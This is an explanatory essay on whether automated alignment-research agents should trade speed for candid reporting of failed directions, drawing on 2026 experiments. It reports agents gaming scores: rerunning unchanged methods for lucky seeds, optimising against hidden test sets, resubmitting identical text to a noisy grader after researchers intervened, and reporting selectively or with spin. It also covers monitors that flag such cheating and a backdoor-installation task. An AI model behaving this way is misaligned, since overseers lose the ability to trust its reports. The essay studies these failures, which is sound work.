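# Research speed versus honest reporting of dead ends in automated alignment work

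## The choice between a fast researcher and a candid one

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* explains that alignment concerns a system's motives, not its knowledge or morals, so an aligned system can still fail through incompetence or loyally help a swindler. The failures researchers study include deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's stated belief even when it is false) and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

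AI agents now do part of this research. An agent is a language model with tools for writing and running code over many steps, and an automated alignment researcher is an agent that proposes, runs and reports experiments on making AI systems behave as intended. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes such experiments from conceptual work on what alignment should mean and from the engineering of particular systems. Current agents are best suited to experiments, which also produce many failures, and somebody has to decide what to do with those failures.

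*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a typical research loop, built at the AI company Anthropic. Each agent reads a survey of earlier methods and a leaderboard of scores so far, ranks a few candidate methods, and writes up its first choice as a short paper before testing the method. A second model checks the code against the rules. The agent then trains a small model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, sends it to a separate program for scoring, and posts the result on a forum. Five agents repeat this loop in parallel for up to 48 hours.

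In this section, a direction is one candidate approach to a research problem, such as training a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. A run is one execution of an experiment, such as training a model once with a particular random seed (the number that determines the random elements of training). Testing a direction may take many runs.

Both people and other agents read the agents' reports. People rely on the short papers because the agents produce far more methods than anyone could check by rerunning them. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect people to combine many such reports into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that the next AI system is not pursuing a hidden objective. Later agents depend on the written record even more heavily. In Chen and colleagues' system, every iteration starts as a fresh session,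 and a memory file carries over what the agent has tried and how it scored. Agents working in parallel read the forum so that they can build on one another's work instead of duplicating it.

### Two researchers of equal skill

A laboratory might have to choose between two automated alignment researchers that are equally likely to pick a direction that works and equally likely to misread a result. The selective researcher tests directions faster, reports its successes and leaves out most of its failures. The candid researcher is slower and reports every direction it tried, along with the strength of the evidence. Which one should the laboratory want?

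Suppose the selective researcher gets through twelve directions a day and the candid researcher eight, which makes the candid one 1.5 times slower. Whether that is too slow depends on the break-even slowdown, which is how many times slower the candid researcher can be and still do as well as the selective one. Doing well has to be measured by how soon everyone who uses the reports, as a group, reaches a solution. An agent with fewer successes of its own may still help the group get there sooner.

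The candid researcher spends some of the extra time writing. Additional runs may take up more, because a report of failure is of little use unless the test was fair.

A dead end is a direction that does not solve the problem under the stated conditions, but it might work under others. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. Directions that used reinforcement learning (training by reward) mostly failed on the small models tested, but the researchers think they might work on more capable ones.

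A null result, meaning a test that found no effect, may or may not show that a research direction is a dead end. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that negative findings typically record that no positive effect was found, not that one was disproved. Wen and colleagues describe how an idea can score badly without being a dead end, because the updates to the model grow out of control during training. A search procedure that uses only scores may drop the direction, whereas an agent that reads the training log can correct the settings, rerun the experiment and perhaps get a strong result.

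In a failure report, a researcher states that a direction was tried and failed, under what conditions, and ideally why. "Reweighting the data did not help" barely meets this definition. A useful report includes the model size, the number of seeds, the settings, the smallest improvement the test could have detected, and whether training ran normally. Failure reports can also be wrong. A false null is a reported failure of a direction that works, and a false win is a reported success that is not real.

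### Silence, spin, fabrication and honest error

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) observes that a report can depart from the work behind it in several ways, and that commentary on AI-written research tends to call them all fabrication. The differences matter because they affect what a reader can do about each kind of departure.

A report that omits failures can badly mislead readers about the evidence, even if every sentence in it is true. For example, an agent might test twenty directions and report only the one that appears to work. If none of the twenty works and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one apparent success is 64%.

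Spin means reporting a failure where a careful reader could find it, but drawing attention to something else. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature* (Chiu, Grundy and Bero, 2017) reviews 35 reports on the practice, many of which use a definition that covers reporting strategies "whatever their motive". In one of these reports, on 43 trials of wound care, the main text of 32 trials included at least one statistically non-significant outcome, but only 12 of the abstracts did. People who read only the abstract would usually have missed these failures.

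Fabrication means reporting a result that no experiment produced. Honest error means reporting something false in good faith, for instance because of a bug or a mislabelled file. The two can look identical from outside. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numbers in papers by AI agents against the agents' own files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in those files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. Most of the unsupported numbers were therefore not invented, but it is unclear why the agents attached them to the wrong work.

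The selective researcher in the thought experiment leaves out its dead ends but misreports nothing. Its successes are as real as the candid researcher's, and it describes them as accurately.

A researcher may leave out a dead end without meaning to hide it. US rules on research misconduct take intent into account. *Research misconduct* (2024), in the Code of Federal Regulations, excludes honest error and differences of opinion, and the rule as printed in the Federal Register (2024) requires that someone acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Intent matters for blame, but the next researcher loses the same week on the same dead end whatever the reason it went unreported.

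People usually leave dead ends unreported for mundane reasons. *Reproducibility* (2025) lists the rejection of studies with negative results, the time it takes to write them up and the lack of citations for them. In an automated system, the cause can be a step in the software. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) draws attention to the mechanism in "AI scientist" systems that selects which results advance from one stage to the next. If the stage that writes the paper receives only the best candidate, it will leave out the others, even if nothing in the system was designed to hide them.

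Training can produce the same habit. According to Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, AI agents on difficult tasks often oversell their work and fail to mention problems, and other agents believe the write-ups. The essay attributes this mainly to poor rewards during training on tasks that are hard to check, rather than to deliberate sabotage. It draws mostly on one researcher's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which newer models have since replaced, and it gives a 70% chance that the behaviour will be much reduced within a year. Other agents have erred in the opposite direction. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), reviewers of the code and logs found that the agents had dropped their initial, more marketable claims in favour of negative results.

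### The argument for candour

The case for the slower researcher rests on four premises.

1. Others will search the same space of directions.
2. Failure reports change what those others do.
3. They cannot infer the failures from silence.
4. The time that candour costs is less than the time it saves.

*The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2016) makes a similar economic argument about firms. In its model, companies hide their dead ends because they gain when competitors work in the wrong direction, and the competitors waste effort on projects that someone already knows to be fruitless. Two agents in the same laboratory have no such rivalry, but withholding a dead end leads to the same waste whatever the motive.

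The first premise has good support where the agents are copies of one model. Research agents explore a narrower range of questions than people do, according to the survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 98% of the methods that agents proposed for reducing sycophancy used the same published technique. Wen and colleagues found that parallel agents converged on a few directions when they weren't given different starting points, and that assigning each agent its own direction largely prevented this. Whoever organises the search can therefore partly control the overlap, and a team with well-separated assignments has less to gain from failure reports.

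Evidence for the second premise is thinner. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum from their system, the agents closed 17.1% of the gap to a perfect score on sycophancy, compared with 23.3% with the forum. Each condition was run only once, and the forum carried successes as well as failures, so the drop does not show how much the failure reports contributed. Agents also have to see a report before it can affect their work. Wen and colleagues got better results by copying all findings into each agent's workspace than by making the agents query a database.

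The third premise depends on what readers know. If they knew that the selective researcher had tested a direction, and that it always reports its successes, its silence would be as informative as a failure report. Usually they don't know. Suppose a reader gives a direction a 10% chance of working and thinks there is a 30% chance that the selective researcher has already tested it, and suppose tests never err. Silence then lowers the 10% to about 7%, which gives the reader little reason to look elsewhere, whereas a failure report lowers it to zero.

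The fourth premise is a matter of accounting. Let a test take *t* hours, let candour add *c* hours to it, and let *r* be the average number of repeated tests that one failure report prevents. If nearly every direction fails, candour pays when

*c* < *r* × *t*.

The candid researcher takes (*t* + *c*)/*t* times as long over each direction, so the break-even slowdown is 1 + *r*. If a test takes ten hours (*t*), candour adds two (*c*) and *r* = 0.3, each failure report takes two hours and saves three. The candid researcher then takes 1.2 times as long, which is below the break-even point of 1.3. This simple version treats all hours as equally valuable, whoever spends them and whenever, and it ignores false nulls and the time readers spend on reports. It does show why the first three premises are needed. If nobody else searches the same space, nobody acts on the reports, or everybody could have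 guessed the failures, then *r* is zero and candour justifies no slowdown.

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* is optimistic about *c*, arguing that AI can write up and circulate negative results automatically, quickly and at low cost. That is plausible for the writing, but finding out whether a null result reflects a dead end or a bad setting takes additional runs, which cost as much as any others.

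### The argument for speed

The rival argument begins with a deadline.

1. Researchers need alignment methods before much more capable AI systems arrive, and a late solution is worth far less.
2. One working direction may be enough, and the researcher that tests more directions is likely to find it sooner.
3. Readers can check a reported success without knowing what failed.

Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Anthropic, explains the reasoning for the first premise in an essay on automating alignment research. If AI labour greatly speeds up the development of more capable systems while safety work still waits on slow and scarce people, those people probably run out of time. A numerical example illustrates the second premise. Suppose each direction has an independent 2% chance of working and the deadline is five days away. The selective researcher tests twelve directions a day, or sixty in total,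 and has a 70% chance of at least one success, while the candid researcher tests forty and has a 55% chance. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) adds that sheer volume might make up for a lack of "research taste", the sense of which ideas are worth testing.

The third premise holds best where a program can score the result. Anthropic chose its problem for that reason, but concedes that most alignment problems are not nearly as neat. Bowkis and colleagues explain that nobody can safely put an advanced system in a position to do serious harm to see what happens, so researchers measure stand-ins, such as honesty tests, and then judge how closely a good score relates to the behaviour they care about. A reader making that judgement would want to know if the same method had failed on four other stand-ins.

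Even if all three premises are granted, they don't show that a fast researcher is better than a candid one. The candid researcher might be less likely to find the solution itself but save the other researchers enough time that the group finds it sooner. To rule this out, an advocate of speed has to deny the fourth premise of the argument for candour and hold that repeating dead ends uses fewer resources than the reports that would have prevented them. This is quite plausible for short tests, since a careful failure report on a half-hour training run may take longer to produce, find and read than the run takes to repeat. It is much less plausible for an experiment that occupies a large model for several days.

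Advocates of speed can also argue that a false null result leads everyone who trusts it to abandon a direction. If a selective researcher leaves the failure unreported, the next agent may still test that direction on a larger model or with better settings. A candid researcher states how strong its evidence is, but this limits the damage only if readers treat a weak null result as weak.

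## What faster experimentation delivers

The two imaginary researchers differed in how many directions they tested per day. Laboratories that describe their own speed usually count something easier to log, such as runs or hours of agent time, although the goal is to solve problems. The numbers of runs completed, directions tested and problems solved per day can change independently. An agent that trains one model with forty random seeds completes forty runs but tests only one direction. Even if it tests forty directions, it solves nothing when none of them contains the answer, or when the score it is raising has little to do with the problem.

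Even if more runs do mean more directions, the rest of the work may not speed up. Suppose experiments take up half of a project's time, and choosing questions, interpreting results and checking them take up the other half. Making the experiments twelve times faster would make the project only 1.8 times faster, and even instant experiments would only double its speed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), which describes how its staff use agents, reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level in August since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI nonetheless expects overall progress to lag behind such counts, because the tasks that are hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' effort and because computing power is limited. Its computing power had also grown a lot since 2025, which may explain part of the record.

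Two experiments at Anthropic allow a closer look, since they record both how much the agents tried and how far they got.

### Weak-to-strong supervision

People may soon have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In April 2026, Wen and colleagues gave agents a problem that stands in for this one. A small language model, the teacher, labels training data and makes many mistakes. A larger model, the student, learns from those labels. The agents must find a training method that brings the student close to the accuracy it would reach with correct labels. In the main version, the models judge which of two chat replies is better.

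The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR. If *w* is the teacher's accuracy, *c* the student's accuracy after training on correct labels, and *s* its accuracy after training with the method under test, then

PGR = (*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*).

A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means the teacher's mistakes did no harm. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.75.

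Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days at $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid human researchers in its next experiment, their week cost about $17,000. The agents therefore got much further for a similar sum. A laboratory can also start nine more agents far more easily than it can hire two more people.

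The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because they could invent new methods while the people only tuned existing ones. The agents could also submit answers to the scoring program as often as they liked, so they were in effect tuning their methods to the test. But this can't explain the whole gap, because the best method also worked on two other kinds of data after the researchers adjusted its settings.

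Testing more directions clearly helped. When each agent had an assigned direction, the team improved faster and ended with a higher score. The agents also succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. People with a week to spend would probably have skipped those directions and never found out which ones worked.

More runs did not always mean more progress. In early trials, agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of steps rushed from planning into full training. Agents without one first ran small experiments to check the assumption behind an idea, trained in full only if it held, and got better results. Wen and colleagues did not confirm this pattern at full scale.

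The gains were smaller on data that the agents had not used to develop the methods. The researchers tested two methods on mathematics and coding problems, allowing changes to the settings but not to the design. The highest-scoring method worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code because it relied heavily on the student's guesses before training, which were much worse for code.

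Wen and colleagues also tried one of the top methods at production scale, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training infrastructure. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong and corrects the labels accordingly. It had scored 0.78 on the small models, but on Sonnet 4 the best configuration improved performance by only half a point, which is within the noise. The correction depends on how strongly the student prefers one reply to the other before training, and on production data those preferences were too weak to be useful. The researchers suspect that they elicited the preferences badly, since they tried only a forced choice between A and B and never let the model reason first. The method may therefore not be a dead end despite the null result, and the description is detailed enough for someone else to continue the work.

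The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Some exploited accidental patterns in the data, and others misused the scoring program. The researchers had not predicted any of these shortcuts.

Picking lucky random seeds is a form of selective reporting. The same method scores slightly differently with each seed. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many seeds, kept the one that scored best, used it to train the next generation of models, and repeated the process. Suppose a method scores 0.50 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05 across seeds. The best of twenty seeds will score about 0.59. If an agent reports only that run, the result is real, but readers will overestimate the method by nearly a fifth. Reporting all twenty scores removes the error and takes no extra computing. The other nineteen runs also count towards the agent's speed, although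 they test no new direction.

### Ten alignment failures

In Anthropic's August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used the research loop described earlier, with its short papers, half-hour training runs and shared forum. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten failures, one at a time, in open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure. A method's score on a benchmark is the share of the gap it closes between the untrained model and a perfect result, and its overall score is the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third therefore scores zero, so an agent cannot score well by improving results on one benchmark and ignoring the rest.

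An automatic check rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematical ability, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. The researchers also kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents. They tested the leading methods on these benchmarks, on larger models, and in simulated conversations where another AI system tried to provoke the bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues report the following results on the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve. Reward hacking here means exploiting a flawed measure of success, prompt injection means obeying instructions hidden in the material a model processes, and a jailbreak is a disguise for a harmful request.

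| Alignment failure | Methods tried | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 44 | 96% |
| Deception | 163 | 82% |
| Prompt injection | 151 | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | 152 | 67% |
| Social bias | 170 | 60% |
| Privacy violation | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | 162 | 41% |
| Hallucination | 200 | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 188 | 39% |
| Sycophancy | 221 | 26% |

The agents made the most progress on the failure with the fewest attempts and the least progress on the one with the most attempts. The extra attempts probably did no harm. A search ended after 48 hours or when its score levelled off, so the agents may have made more attempts on a problem because it was hard. Still, the number of methods tried is a poor measure of how much of a problem the agents solved. The 221 methods for sycophancy also cover far fewer than 221 distinct directions, because the agents working on it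 relied almost entirely on one published technique.

For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and the gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety research each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They covered seven of the ten failures, and on those the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap on average across several searches, while six people's proposals averaged 20%. Those figures compare the agents' best methods with the average human proposal, and the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

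Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. They add that the agents' figure is too high because it is the best of about 150 noisy scores. Seed picking produces the same bias, although nobody set out to exploit it here.

Some agents did try to exploit it. After the searches, a monitoring model read the records of all 1,601 attempts and flagged 39 for cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had rerun an unchanged method hoping for a better score. One agent, in its reasoning, called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one flagged attempt, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three in its ranking, and none became the method the researchers reported.

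Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their benchmarks are stand-ins for how a model behaves in use, and that they did not test whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks. They note that researchers at leading laboratories, with more time and resources, might have produced better ideas than the 28 volunteers. The models' ability to follow instructions fell under all ten of the best methods, and on five failures it fell by 9.5 to 12 points. All the methods still passed the check for damage because, with so few test questions, it could detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. The finding of "no significant loss of capability" is therefore weak evidence that the methods did no damage.

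In the experiment closest to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. In around 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score in simulated conversations. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closes 72%. But the agent was optimising that score, so the result does not show that it nearly matched the full training in other respects.

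### Research speed across whole laboratories

Individual experiments can run very fast without the laboratory solving problems much sooner, and the companies' own figures for the size of the overall effect differ.

OpenAI's agents have become much better at self-contained tasks. According to the November 2026 update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, they completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates were 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A laboratory will overstate its speed if it counts flawed work as done, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

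Agent activity at OpenAI has grown much faster than the measured pace of progress. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) states that the time agents work for each researcher rose elevenfold, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per calendar day. It also reports that progress since August 2025, on OpenAI's version of a general index of model capability, has run at 16.4 points a year. That is about a sixth faster than the 14 points a year in an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that goes back to late 2024. The periods differ, so the figures do not yield an exact rate of return on agent time.

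Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant end-to-end speed-up of its AI research. AI wrote more than 75% of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person's input. According to the Russian report *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an internal index of 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, a difference that was not statistically significant. The later rate is 30% higher, however, so the data do not rule out a real acceleration. By 30 November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was attributing the faster pace of development to AI that helps to build its successors, but Mint's article on his claim, *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*, contains no new measurement of the effect.

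The highest estimate concerns Anthropic. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining the company's data. It found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considers these self-reports very weak evidence. If they are roughly right, the gap between 12 and 1.9 resembles the earlier example, in which half the work speeds up twelvefold and the other half does not.

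METR's estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed, so outsiders cannot settle the matter. The capability indices also rely largely on tasks with clear answers and do not measure how quickly anyone solves alignment problems.

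### Why speed may still be worth more

People are the scarcest input to alignment research. Wen and colleagues report having far more promising directions than researchers to pursue them, so time a person spends on a well-defined problem is taken from vaguer, riskier questions that need human judgement. Companies can move people into the field. OpenAI's documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September 2026, but agent time has grown much faster.

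Agents are also cheap. Model use cost roughly $4 an hour in the August experiment, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Agents may also need little guidance on well-defined problems. Chen and colleagues started 30 searches from a human researcher's idea and 30 without one, and the two groups did about equally well. On this view, a fast agent with poor records is still worth its cost if it frees someone for more important work.

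Alignment research also has to keep pace with the systems it studies. If AI shortens the time between model generations from six months to three, a four-month safety study no longer finishes before the next model arrives. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, warns that each faster generation leaves less time to verify that a model is safe before it helps to build the next one. This may already be happening. Anthropic has defined a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress as roughly twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's report that the company has crossed it. A candid researcher that takes 1.5 times as long over each direction might then deliver thorough findings about a model that is no longer in use. Still, this favours the selective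 researcher only if its extra tests lead to earlier solutions.

Cheap runs make repeated failures easier to tolerate. Five agents working for 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost $960 in model use. A typical search tries 150 to 220 methods, so each method costs about $4 to $6, plus half an hour on one graphics processor. Ten minutes of a person's time to read a failure report costs $25, so letting an agent repeat the dead end can cost less than having a person read about it. This advantage disappears if another agent reads the report, because ten minutes of its time costs less than a dollar.

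Runs were this cheap because the failures under study show up quickly in small models. Chen and colleagues expect that harder failures may appear only when an agent works for days, and that observing them reliably could take many long runs. They worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Their own experiments were slower on the larger model. On nine of the ten failures in small models, the agents together tried at least three methods an hour, while the search on the early version of Opus 4.8 covered a little under one an hour. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but on those figures a repeated dead end took up about 70 minutes of the search on the large model and less than 20 on the small ones.

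## How research agents report their failures

A short paper or a leaderboard entry can be accurate and still leave out most of what an agent did. To judge a reported result, a reader needs to know every direction the agent tried, how many runs it gave each, how it chose what to report, and how strong the evidence is for both the failures and the successes.

Readers who know how many tests an agent ran still need to know how it chose which result to report. Suppose two agents each test thirty things that have no effect, and each reports one result with a p-value of 0.03. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least that strong if there is no real effect.) One agent named its main test in advance, so it had a 3% chance of a result this strong. The other reported the smallest of its thirty p-values, which had about a 60% chance of being 0.03 or lower.

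Research software rarely supplies even the number of runs. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) audited 50 popular repositories for training and evaluating agents. None reported, alongside its headline scores, how many runs had failed, stopped with an error or been skipped. The number of runs matters because agents' results vary so much by chance. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimates that detecting one model upgrade on its coding task would take about 21 runs of each version. The highest scores on that task also came disproportionately from runs that broke the rules, so a researcher who reports only the best run is more likely to report one that broke them.

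### Selection built into the software

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested how two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, choose which of their experiments to write up. Both systems can plan experiments, run them and draft a paper without human help.

The researchers invented a task that the underlying language models could not have seen in training. Each item is a sequence of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red" determines its label. The systems had to train models that predict the labels. Researchers normally train on one set of data, choose among candidates on a second (the validation set), and run a single final check on a third (the test set). If a system chooses by test score, that score no longer works as a final check, because the winner may have been lucky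 on the test set.

The researchers took five finished candidates from each of 20 projects, all ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test sets. They recorded which candidate each system's scoring step selected. Then they reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test result, and repeated the selection. Each condition had 200 trials.

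| System and condition | Chose the best candidate | Chose the worst candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory, original scores | 78.5% | 1% |
| Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | 43.5% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2, original scores | 82% | 0% |
| The AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed | 31.5% | 49% |

"Best" and "worst" refer to the training and validation results, which stayed the same. The test scores therefore influenced both systems' choices, heavily in the case of The AI Scientist v2. The reversed scores are artificial, though, since a candidate that does badly in validation rarely does best on the test. The experiment doesn't measure how much the scoring step inflates the results in a typical paper.

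Other omissions by these systems look more like carelessness than attempts to make the results look better. In another experiment, the researchers mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test items, which should have capped accuracy at 80% or 70%. Three of The AI Scientist v2's twenty projects still reported 100% accuracy. The system had replaced the data with an easier set of its own or used only part of the data it was given, and its papers did not always mention this. Which of two accuracy measures Agent Laboratory reported depended on their order in its instructions. With one order, it always reported only the first measure, even when the second would have made the result look better. With the reverse order, it usually reported both. The researchers found no evidence that either system deliberately chose measures that made its results look better.

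These early results come from systems that ran on 2025 models and followed a fixed sequence of stages. Most later studies test general-purpose coding agents, which decide what to try and what to write down.

### Claims that do not match the work

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three research agents write 117 computer science papers and compared each paper with the files behind it. The reported results did not match the files in 5% of papers by OpenAI's Codex, 31% by Anthropic's Claude Code and 77% by Moonshot's Kimi Code. All three had the same brief guidelines, so the differences probably come from the agents. Kimi Code also spent the least time on its papers, about 4 hours each compared with 13 for Claude Code, and Zhang and colleagues think it cut its experiments short.

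All three agents used models from early 2026, but newer agents have similar problems. *Into the Unknown* (2026) gave nine agents 15 open problems in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics, and asked for a follow-up to a published paper on each. Only 21 of the 135 submissions passed an integrity check by a language model. Alfaqeeh and colleagues, who counted the misattributed numbers in these submissions, also found that the criteria for overt cheating, such as test answers written into the code, almost never applied. The submissions failed mainly because the write-up did not match the work. The exact pass rate is unreliable, since a second judge passed twice as many papers in a sample of 30.

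This kind of mismatch can make a failure look like a success. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' claims with the logged results in 119 records of work on open-ended tasks, including chip design and further training of language models. Only 16–29% of the claimed improvements were real, and agents based later work on false ones.

The same records contain false nulls, in which an agent read a real gain as "no improvement". These made up 1% of the "no improvement" readings in one set of results and 20% in another. If the higher figure is typical of some kinds of work, a reader who drops every direction an agent calls a failure will lose one working direction for every four real dead ends.

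Shi and colleagues also measured what agents do when evidence contradicts one of their ideas. An agent gets credit if it later repairs the idea or states a cause for the failure, but not if it only notes that the idea failed. On the language-model tasks, the four models with at least five scored records repaired or explained 43–67% of contradicted ideas on average. For the other 33–57%, the next researcher could learn that an idea had failed but not why. Models that keep their reasoning out of the record are hard to score, so these figures may not apply to them.

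### Agents competing for a score

In 2026, the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, a research organisation, published three case studies that show agents' behaviour in more detail. In each session, four to six Claude agents worked on one task, usually for about 16 hours, and submitted a couple of hundred findings. Each finding had a hypothesis and a result. A program scored each finding and posted the score on a leaderboard. The agents could read one another's submissions.

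The researchers could not read everything, so they used check-ins. Partway through a session, they copied an agent's conversation and asked the copy what it was working on. A second model then rated how well the agent's goal and behaviour matched what the researchers wanted. Many of the answers were frank, though an agent can lie in a check-in.

In the first case, the agents had to teach a model bundles of made-up associations, such as the colour red with dogs and triangles, without making it less coherent. Scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the session had gone well. But the check-ins showed that one agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor, and another had stopped using the public test and was optimising directly against the hidden one. A third had decided that the score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten nearly identical entries in a row,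 hoping one would score well by chance. The leaderboard recorded all of these submissions, but a reader who saw only the rising scores would have mistaken them for real research.

Another task had no clear measure of success. The agents had to collect evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions had taken over the AI safety community, and a language model graded the post. The agents worked out that the grades were noisy and began resubmitting the same text until it scored well. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The researchers intervened to ask for proper research, but the agents prioritised their original instruction to maximise the score. A second session, with a different Claude model and no interventions, went similarly. The team notes that fixing the conclusion in advance may have made the agents more willing to misbehave.

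In the most successful session, the agents had to give a model a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) that would survive further training. The first methods already got the maximum score, so the leaderboard could not show any further improvement. The agents then devised harder tests, used them to compare methods, and found a way to make the backdoor last. When the team repeated the session with one fewer agent, the agents did roughly the same thing.

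Arcadia's researchers think the agents did better work because they could no longer chase the score. That is plausible, but the three tasks differed in many other ways. For example, installing a backdoor is a concrete engineering problem, so agents can check their own progress more easily than when they write an argument about Claude's influence. The agents' descriptions of their work during the session also became so compressed and full of private jargon that people struggled to follow them, which would limit the usefulness of even a complete list of dead ends.

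Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a similar pattern in InnovationEval, another 2026 case study. Agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. Their transcripts show that they did this knowingly. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the evaluation excluded this kind of selection.

Agents do not always behave this way when there is a leaderboard. Chen and colleagues used one in their experiments on ten alignment failures, and their monitor flagged few attempts as cheating. The monitor may have missed some, but their system also made selective reporting harder. Each agent described its method before training, and the software froze that description and attached the result later. A second model rejected any description that differed materially from the code or left out an important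 detail. The agent therefore could not drop a scored method from the record or change its rationale after seeing a bad result. But a description written in advance cannot explain why the method failed.

### Agents looking for a finding

Agents also report selectively when nobody ranks them. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulated 100 trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome. Each dataset covered 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, measured 6 and 12 months later. They asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding" and let them choose the outcome, the participants to include and the analysis details. They also asked the agents to explain their choice and discuss the finding's exploratory nature.

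In datasets without any effect, an analysis chosen in advance would be significant (a p-value of 0.05 or less) about 5% of the time. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in 98% of them, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 54%. Luna had searched for a significant result and then presented it as if it had made a single test. The analyses it chose were not at fault, since they gave significant results only 4.1–5.9% of the time, depending on the analysis, when the researchers applied them to new data without any effect.

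Many agents disclosed the search. Sol, Sonnet and Opus corrected nearly all of their significant findings for the number of tests they had run, which by their own count was typically more than 300. Luna did so for 58%. But the p-value the agents gave for the finding itself was never the corrected one, and they included the correction in the opening of the report for only 7–25% of significant findings. This is spin in the sense used earlier. The agents' counts were also unreliable. When Sol analysed real data, the number of tests it counted ranged from 6 to 194 across repeated sessions.

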